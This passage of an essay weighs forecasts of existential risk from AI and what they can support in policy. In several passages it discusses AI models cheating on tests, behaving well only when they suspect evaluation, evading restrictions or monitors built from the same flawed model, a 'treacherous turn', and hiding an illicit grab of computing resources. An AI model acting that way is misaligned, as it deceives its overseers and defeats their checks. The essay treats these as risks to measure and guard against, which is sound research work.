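The most thorough attempt to collect judgements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants spent those months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

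Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. Some thought AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

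More recent surveys show similar gaps. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the institute to survey eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). Participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The median expert gave more than 18% for every event, and the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5%. With only 18 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters, as in 2022.

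The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

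| Year | Group | Event by 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2% |
| 2026 | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 10% |

This table doesn't show that experts have become more worried, because the later survey was about a much less severe event and its figures are conditional on how fast AI improves. Those figures show how much an expert's estimate can depend on a prediction about technology. An expert who thinks that slow and rapid progress are equally likely should put the risk at about 6%, and her estimate will change as she learns which kind of progress is happening.

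The wording of a question can affect estimates more than what the respondents know. In a survey that titotal describes, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers then showed members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be far off, but the survey provides no way to tell which.

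### Why agreement among language models proves little

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, provides a good test of whether agreement makes estimates trustworthy, as one might expect if disagreement makes them untrustworthy. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered.

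The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, a range more than five times as wide.

The models' mean estimate is 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the 241 models were independent, the mean would be very precise, with a standard error of 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points. But the models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys of experts, and developers train them in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and concluded that their position is unlikely to be an independent judgement.

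If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. If the models all repeat the same mistake, ρ is 1, and the whole group is worth one model. Nobody can measure this correlation from the answers alone, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction and leaves no trace in the spread.

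Some of the results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models gave higher probabilities, with the typical estimate rising from 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Kauk considers whether more capable models have some information about their own abilities, but stresses that the study does not show this. The expensive models may simply have learned more of the literature on AI risk. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses, though it raised the upper end of their ranges.

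Agreement among people can arise in a similar way. The organizers of the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers. This works if the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to find out the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when there is little evidence, forecasters may score better by starting from the medians of the last tournament. Later estimates could then converge even if forecasters learned nothing about AI.

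The estimates for asteroids over 140 m also agree, but thousands of later discoveries could have contradicted the early estimates. An estimate from a new language model trained on the old surveys does not test them in the same way.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record cannot help us judge their estimate of extinction risk from AI, because it would not reveal a habit of greatly overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million.

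Suppose we score them with the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who gives an event probability q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, and higher scores are better. For an event with a true probability of 0.5%, F's expected score is

0.005 ln 0.005 + 0.995 ln 0.995 ≈ −0.0315,

and G's is

0.005 ln 0.01 + 0.995 ln 0.99 ≈ −0.0330.

F does better by about 0.0015. F's average advantage over all events with true probabilities below 1% is about 0.0025. But only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, and the two are identical on the rest, so F's average advantage over all events is about 0.000025.

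Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, which makes its standard deviation about 0.32. The random error in an average of N scores is 0.32/√N. For that error to shrink to the size of F's advantage, N must be about

(0.32 / 0.000025)² ≈ 160 million.

This agrees with their answer, on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, another common rule, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, they get about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect the habit in practice.

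That conclusion is too strong, because the example makes F and G forecast different events. Much of the luck comes from which events each forecaster happens to get. If both answer the same questions, most of it cancels out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to give F a 95% chance of scoring higher. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would do. Larger exaggerations are easier still to catch. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of them will happen. Had 1% been right, the probability of that result would have been only

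0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Researchers could test whether someone habitually overestimates rare events by asking for enough forecasts of rare events whose outcomes will soon be known. This becomes impractical for very small probabilities, because showing that someone's 1-in-10,000 forecasts are too high would take about 30,000 of them. And a forecaster who is careful about one-in-a-million floods or bank failures may not be as careful about AI.

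When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. So even if short-term skill carries over to forecasting extinction, these results don't show which estimate to favour.

The same results weaken a concession by Narayanan and Kapoor. They prefer superforecasters' estimates if policymakers must use such estimates at all, because earlier research found that domain experts forecast less well. On the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters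 had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

### Unreliable in both directions

Most of the reasons for distrusting a probability of 10% also apply to a probability of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They add that a high estimate has become a sign of belonging within parts of the AI safety community.

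They also blame the scoring rules. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so someone who is unsure has a reason to choose a number towards the top of her range. But part of this effect is correct arithmetic. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her overall probability should be the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the top of her range because the higher possibility contributes nearly all of the risk.

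Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They set these aside because they think people who cite high estimates to argue for restricting AI development should have to justify those estimates. But deciding who must defend a policy does not make a low estimate more likely to be right. A reader of their essay asked how, if the risk is so uncertain, they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The objection is fair, because both claims depend on some view of how large the risk is.

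Alexander made a similar complaint about the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press, and that extinction was only one of many distant possibilities. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but that would not be a reason to relax. We also couldn't put the danger at 1% by listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which involves killing us, because anyone could lower that figure by adding harmless scenarios to the list.

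Yet this objection is also a problem for Alexander's own rule that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about AI could divide the future into extinction and survival, which gives extinction 50%, or into extinction, disempowerment and safety, which gives it 33%. Alexander replies that nobody is that ignorant about AI. That seems right, but it means that the probability has to come from what people know about AI, and the 50% rule adds nothing to that.

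Ignorance can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. People who choose 5% or 10% for human extinction from AI because it sounds modest may be making the same mistake.

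A moderate estimate is not automatically a cautious one. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that AI will cause extinction. To reach 10%, she needs evidence about 1,100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. To go from 10% to 90%, she needs only another factor of 81. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* makes this point about people who think uncertainty should hold their estimates down to a moderate level. Someone at 10% already trusts the arguments for danger a great deal. If she doubts them, she has as much reason to fall back towards 1 in 10,000 as to stay at 10%.

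Defenders of forecasting argue instead that numbers are useful even when they are unreliable. An employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. In the employee's example, one person puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both say they would be more worried if AI helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a probability of 1% and would raise her estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second expects the attack and would go up only to 10.2%.

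The first person's numbers turn out to be inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it, already makes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

ten times her stated total. She has to change one of the three figures. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had called extinction "very unlikely" and an attack "unlikely", so the numbers helped even though none of them came from data. They helped her to reason, however, and a consistent set of numbers can still be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to forecasting as a way of thinking. They object to governments imposing costs on people because of the result.

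### What a record without catastrophes can show

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not settle on one probability for an AI catastrophe. Its examples come from two well-known writers on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway without new technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects such AI to kill everyone, replied with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid that people welcome because they hope it will make them immortal.

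The argument assumes that a reasoner should start by giving simpler theories higher probabilities. A theory is simpler if its shortest description is shorter, and each extra bit halves its starting probability. But the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. Yudkowsky's concepts make catastrophe easy to describe, while Bostrom's may do the same for a good outcome.

Suppose there are just two groups of theories, a dangerous group in which the probability of catastrophe is 90% and a safe group in which it is 1%. Two reasoners both follow the rules correctly but use different languages. The first reasoner's language describes the dangerous group in 10 fewer bits, so she considers it 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the safe one, and her overall probability of catastrophe is about 89.9%. The second reasoner's language describes the safe group in 10 fewer bits, so his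 overall probability is about 1.1%.

The essay argues that evidence will not bring them together here, as it normally would, because both groups of theories predict the history we have had, in which AI has become more capable without ending the world. The likelihood ratio therefore stays close to 1, as it did for the threshold hypothesis. A post from Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same problem more simply. Someone warns that a new drug may be dangerous, but people take 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg without harm, laughing at each new warning, before a dose of 1,000 mg kills them.

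According to the essay, evidence can even make people disagree more. Suppose a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone with Yudkowsky's concepts may conclude that AI is becoming too powerful to control, while someone with Bostrom's may become more optimistic because they expect the news to frighten governments into regulating AI.

The weak point is the claim that the rival theories predict the existing record equally well. Both may predict that no catastrophe has happened yet, but the record also includes how fast AI has improved, how models behave in tests and how governments have reacted. A theory detailed enough to imply a 90% probability of catastrophe should also imply something about these.

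The tournament shows that opposing groups really do differ on such things. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters gave these probabilities to what actually happened with AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
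| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes are not independent, because all four share a cause, faster progress in general. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is therefore lower than the figure of about 65 that independent outcomes would give, and may be only 3 or 4. Even a ratio of 3 or 4 is evidence for that view, so someone who gave a catastrophe a low probability mainly because she expected AI to improve slowly has good reason to raise it.

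This evidence is much less informative about whether a very capable AI would be dangerous, and the survey by METR suggests that people disagree most deeply about that question. The experts gave a 20% probability that AI progress would become at least three times faster by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. Observing that result would therefore remove most of their disagreement about speed. But the groups still disagreed about extreme events even when they supposed that progress had become ten times faster. The experts mostly took such speed to mean that AI would match humans in general, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

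Present evidence can therefore help people choose between views on how powerful AI will become, but it has so far done little to help them choose between views on what would follow. This failure is smaller than the one the essay describes, and it need not be permanent. For example, the optimist's reading of the security flaws implies that governments will respond, and people can check whether they do. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States government suspended foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models. This is some evidence that governments can act quickly, although a rule aimed only at foreigners may reflect international rivalry more than concern for safety. If people with opposing theories agreed beforehand on how to interpret such events, the likelihood ratio could move far from 1.

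A second argument in the essay concerns the definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody can confirm within a limited time that a loss is permanent, because people might still recover later. Two forecasters who simulated the same futures could therefore classify some of them differently. This is a problem for surveys that ask about "permanent" disempowerment, including the one Kauk gave to the language models. It does not affect questions about observable events, such as the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

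### AI incidents as small impacts

Astronomers learn about rare large objects partly by studying common small ones. AI failures are common enough to count, and studying them might similarly help people learn about rare, much more severe ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did so, from car crashes to biased hiring.

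Researchers can also measure misbehaviour directly, by giving an AI agent the same tasks many times and counting the runs in which it cheats. They know how many runs there were, so they can calculate how often it cheats. The Catalina telescope's log similarly let astronomers work out what they had missed. A database of incidents has no comparable record, so if the number of reports doubles in a year, models may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have paid more attention.

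But neither the database nor a test of this kind provides a size-frequency relation. To fit one, researchers need a measure of size that applies to both the smallest and the largest events, such as the diameter of an asteroid or the number of deaths in a war. An agent that cheats on a programming test kills nobody and costs almost nothing. Researchers could give it a severity score, but they would have to decide how many cheated tests equal one death, and the shape of the curve would depend on that choice.

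We can check whether experts expect AI disasters to follow a curve like the one for wars. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability to at least one by 2050, which corresponds to an average of about one event (−ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97). The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. These figures imply that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 of the harmful events would be that large.

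Such a catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as the smallest event that counts. With the exponent of 0.53 that fits large wars, only about 1 in 6,600 events would be that much larger than the minimum. The comparison is rough, because the 62% estimate is not tied to any particular rate of progress and some of the events might be costly without killing anyone. Still, the gap is so wide that the experts can hardly be thinking of catastrophes as larger versions of ordinary accidents. They seem to expect a different process, such as a loss of control, to produce the worst outcomes. If they are right, we would learn very little about that process from more small accidents, such as car crashes.

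Some small failures have causes that might also matter on a larger scale. When OpenAI was training an early language model, GPT-2, its researchers accidentally reversed a sign in the formula that rewarded good output. Grey and Segerie describe how the model became as offensive as possible while still writing fluently. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. This is a known way for a capable system to pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted, and a similar mistake in a more powerful system could do more harm. On Norton's account of induction, a shared cause of this kind could justify an inference from small failures to large ones. We can't tell from this case how often such mistakes would get past the checks that companies use today.

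Rates of misbehaviour may therefore be more like the failure rates of pumps and valves than the rates of small impacts. A forecaster could use them to estimate how often a model would try to evade a restriction, then multiply by the probability that its overseers would miss the attempt and the probability that a missed attempt would cause great harm. Like the engineers, she would have to account for common causes. Thousands of copies of one model have the same flaws, and if a company also uses that model to monitor the copies, one flaw could both cause an attempt and keep the monitor from noticing it. She would also have no measured rate at which unnoticed attempts lead to catastrophe.

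The rates may also go out of date quickly, because a new model need not behave like the one it replaces. When the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. METR added results for a newer model to the benchmark on 8 May, before the survey closed. Astronomers can combine ten years of observations because the asteroids remain much the same, but ten years of AI data would mix many different models, most of them no longer in use.

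A trend across models could still be informative, even if no single rate is. If misbehaviour fell steadily as models became more capable, that would count against theories in which capability itself makes AI harder to control. But the trend would only be evidence if the tests measured how models behave outside testing. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to have the right aims during training but reveals different ones in use. A model that detects signs that it is being tested could mislead researchers in a similar way.

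Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves in a fraction r of the other cases. If it recognizes a fraction s of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

r(1 − s).

If s were 90%, a measured rate of 2% would mean that the model misbehaves 20% of the time when it suspects nothing. If its suspicions had no effect on its behaviour, the true rate would be 2%. A model that suspects a test may not act on that suspicion, so 20% is an extreme case, but the test result alone cannot rule it out.

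Astronomers had a related problem when their survey missed faint objects, and they solved it by checking which known asteroids the software had found. Companies could try a similar check by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. To calculate the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, a company would have to record how often its models had the opportunity to misbehave and find the cases of misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

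## Reporting and acting on a risk without a reliable probability

Companies may eventually measure how often their AI models misbehave in ordinary use, but governments have to make decisions about AI and engineered diseases before then. An assessor without a reliable probability can still report what she knows about a risk, and that is sometimes enough to choose a policy.

### What to report besides a probability

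Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* distinguishes a probability from the analyst's confidence in it, meaning how sound she thinks her basis for the number is. The paper divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information.

An estimate is reliable if it depends on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor may conclude that a patient probably doesn't have a rare disease because few people have it, or because many tests found no sign of it. The probability could be the same either way, but only the tests are evidence about this patient.

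The range of reasonable opinion can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists base their projections on detailed simulations, but different models and data sets give substantially different results. Conversely, an analyst with strong prior beliefs may mistakenly think that only one answer is reasonable when she has hardly any evidence.

Responsiveness is how much an estimate could change with further study, which matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for more evidence. One set of observations cut the probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon from 4.3% to zero. Nobody can name an observation that would do the same for a 4% probability of extinction from AI.

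An assessor could report all this in a few sentences. She might write that she puts the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, that this estimate rests mostly on judgement, and that informed people's estimates range from below 0.1% to above 10%. She could add that she would double her estimate if models began to evade their developers' controls outside tests.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a decision that depended on confidence in an intelligence judgement. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the rest of the programme, so Hayden gave the judgement "with low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the site because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. By contrast, intelligence reports published before the 2003 invasion of Iraq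 did not make clear how much the conclusion about nuclear weapons depended on prior beliefs.

Too much detail can also confuse people. In 2011, officials' estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ran from 30 or 40% to 95%, and the discussion confused President Obama. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that an analyst can always condense such a range into a single, clearer number. She can do so if she knows how much weight to give each estimate. If she gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10%, the average is about 5%, but if she gives nine times as much weight to 0.1%, it is about 1%. For an unprecedented risk, she has little evidence for choosing either set of weights.

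### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that a person with very little evidence should not have a single number in mind at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags, and a faster computer would not help. Philosophers such as James Joyce, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley conclude that the right response to such evidence is an imprecise probability, for example a range from 10% to 80%. (Unlike the range in partial identification, this one describes what a person believes.)

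Elga rejects imprecise probabilities because they seem to permit foolish choices. Suppose someone offers a woman two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other, and tells her about both in advance. In bet A she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. In bet B she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. If p is the probability of H, her expected gains in dollars are

A: 15 − 25p

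B: 25p − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and bet B if p is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a precise probability will always take at least one bet. But if the woman's probability is a range from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 to her, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. On many theories of imprecise probability, she may decline each bet, and therefore both. That is foolish, because taking both would have earned her $5 whether or not H was true.

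An official could make a similar mistake. She might refuse to pay for safeguards on a new technology because the risk may be only 0.1%, then refuse to license the technology because the risk may be 10%. She has chosen badly if licensing it with safeguards would have been better than doing neither at every probability from 0.1% to 10%.

A simple way to prevent this is to act on the midpoint of the range, which is 45% for the toothpaste. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. The woman would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste at exactly $45, and it is odd for her evidence to support that price if it is too vague to support a probability of 45%.

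In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the woman applies this rule to each bet separately, she declines both. But she knows both are coming, so she can apply it to her whole plan. Her lowest expected gain is −$5 with only bet A, −$7.50 with only bet B, zero with neither and $5 with both, so she takes both.

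This answers Elga's example, and an official can do the same by judging the safeguards and the licence together. However, the rule is very cautious. If her range for the probability of a catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 10%, she will often have to act as if it were 10%, even when the precaution is extremely expensive.

### How probable the catastrophe would have to be

The official may not need to choose a number from her range. She can calculate how probable the catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and then check whether her whole range lies on one side of that figure. If a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, it is worth its cost when

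p > C / (rL).

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people and the official values each life at $1 million, which makes the loss $1,000 trillion. The table shows the break-even probability for measures that would halve the risk.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Is it worth the cost if the probability is between 0.1% and 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 in a million | Yes |
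| $100 billion | 0.02% | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 2% | It depends on the probability |
| $100 trillion | 20% | No |

Two experts who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% can therefore agree to spend $1 billion. They cannot agree in this way on the $10 trillion measure, because its expected benefit is below its cost at 0.1% ($500 billion) and above it at 10% ($50 trillion). They would have to learn more about the risk or look for a cheaper measure.

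The calculation assumes that the official knows how well a measure works, but for an unprecedented risk she may not know this any better than she knows the probability. If the $1 billion measure removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1%, and the range would no longer settle whether to pay for it. A measure that made the catastrophe more likely would not be worth paying for at any probability.

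The official also needs a reason for excluding probabilities as low as 1 in a million from her range, because at that probability the $1 billion measure is worth only $500 million. Her results depend on the value she chooses for a life as well. At $10 million per life, the break-even probability for the $10 trillion measure falls from 2% to 0.2%. If the catastrophe were extinction, she would have to decide whether to count people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

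A measure that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money, since the same $1 billion might save more lives elsewhere. The calculation also leaves out who pays and the option of acting later. If research could narrow the range within a year, the official might do better to wait before spending $10 trillion, unless the danger would arrive first.

### Who has to justify a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say a government has a greater duty to explain a policy that imposes a heavy burden, especially when the burden falls much more on some people than on others. For example, if a government restricted the open release of AI models, companies and users who benefit from open models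 would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could persuade these groups to accept that.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction forecasts fail two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's criteria for confidence, because they lack a sound basis in evidence and the range of reasonable opinion is wide. Officials may not even be able to tell from a number how worried a forecaster is. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she gave AI doom a probability of only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call themselves optimists only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

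Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues for a different burden of proof, under which the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. NASA officials were scornful, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

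Nobody had large statistical trials to rely on then either, and Price thinks people who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since it is also a choice with consequences. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38%, is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, though, because it is unclear whether one flight should correspond to one AI model, a year of development or the whole history of the technology.

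Price borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas between emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price treats AI more like the heart attack, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat restricting AI more like convicting an innocent person. Which comparison fits depends on what a government does after an alarm. A false alarm wastes some money if it leads to a research programme, but it could lead to many deaths if it stops the development of a useful medical technology.

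The two positions are therefore partly compatible, because Price mainly sets a standard for taking a risk seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor set one for imposing burdens on people. A government can investigate a danger before it has reasons that would persuade the public to accept a ban. The positions still conflict if only an early and burdensome restriction would work. Narayanan and Kapoor apply their principle mostly to restrictions, but people who would die in an AI catastrophe equally deserve reasons they can examine for why companies may expose them to that risk.

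Arguments from high stakes can go wrong much as Pascal's wager does. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because they stand to gain eternal happiness and avoid eternal suffering. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in people who treat extinction as an unimaginably large loss because it would prevent all future lives. If L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, so any measure that might slightly reduce the risk is justified, whatever its drawbacks. The calculation then cannot rank policies, because a ban on AI might prevent extinction by AI and a crash programme to build AI might prevent extinction by something else, so both would have infinite expected value.

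Using a finite loss removes part of the problem. With a billion deaths valued as before, a probability of 1 in a billion justifies spending at most $500,000 to halve the risk. But someone could still invent thousands of such threats, or claim a higher probability. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and that answering it requires relying on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he considers the objection irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This will not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that experts have any special knowledge to support those probabilities. A serious warning differs from an invented one because it comes with an account of how the harm would happen that others can test.

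### Warning signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about a catastrophe's probability can still agree on what evidence would change it. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* proposes that they choose an observable event that would have to precede the catastrophe, and agree in advance whether seeing it should raise or lower the estimate. Astronomers already have such an agreement because they all use the same laws of motion. If new measurements move an asteroid's predicted path away from the Earth, nobody can treat them as evidence for a collision.

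The essay's example for epidemics is sustained spread from person to person. Suppose a new animal virus has infected a few people, and Ana gives it a 1% probability of causing a pandemic while Ben gives it 20%. They agree that investigators have a 90% chance of finding sustained spread within three months if the virus will cause a pandemic, and a 5% chance if it won't. If investigators find it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, and Bayes' rule raises Ana's estimate to 15% and Ben's to 82%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, and the estimates fall to 0.1% and 2.6%. Ana and Ben still disagree, but neither can dismiss the result, and further checks would push both estimates towards zero or 100%.

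They could be wrong about the 90%. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Investigators who tested only sick people would have missed much of that spread.

For AI, the essay proposes watching for a system that illicitly acquires $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Someone who expects AI to seek power would think this much more likely than someone who expects it to remain a tool, so both could agree that such a case should raise the estimate. Finding no such case should lower the estimate by less, because a system capable of the theft might also hide it, and an AI catastrophe might not require such a theft. A lower threshold would give an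 earlier warning, but investigators would have to establish that no person had directed the theft.

Researchers can learn something before a theft happens. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest measuring narrower probabilities, such as how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still respond, and how often their response works. A company could rehearse the behaviour 100 times in a controlled setting. If overseers caught it in time in 90 cases and stopped it in 72 of those, they would have failed 28 times. That failure rate would not give the probability of extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that results for current systems may not apply to more capable ones. But rivals could decide before the exercise which failure rate would make them more worried.

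Some AI developers have linked warning signs to actions. In an "if-then commitment", a company promises to take particular safety measures if its model reaches a specified dangerous capability. The company does not have to predict when that will happen. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

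### The UK's National Risk Register

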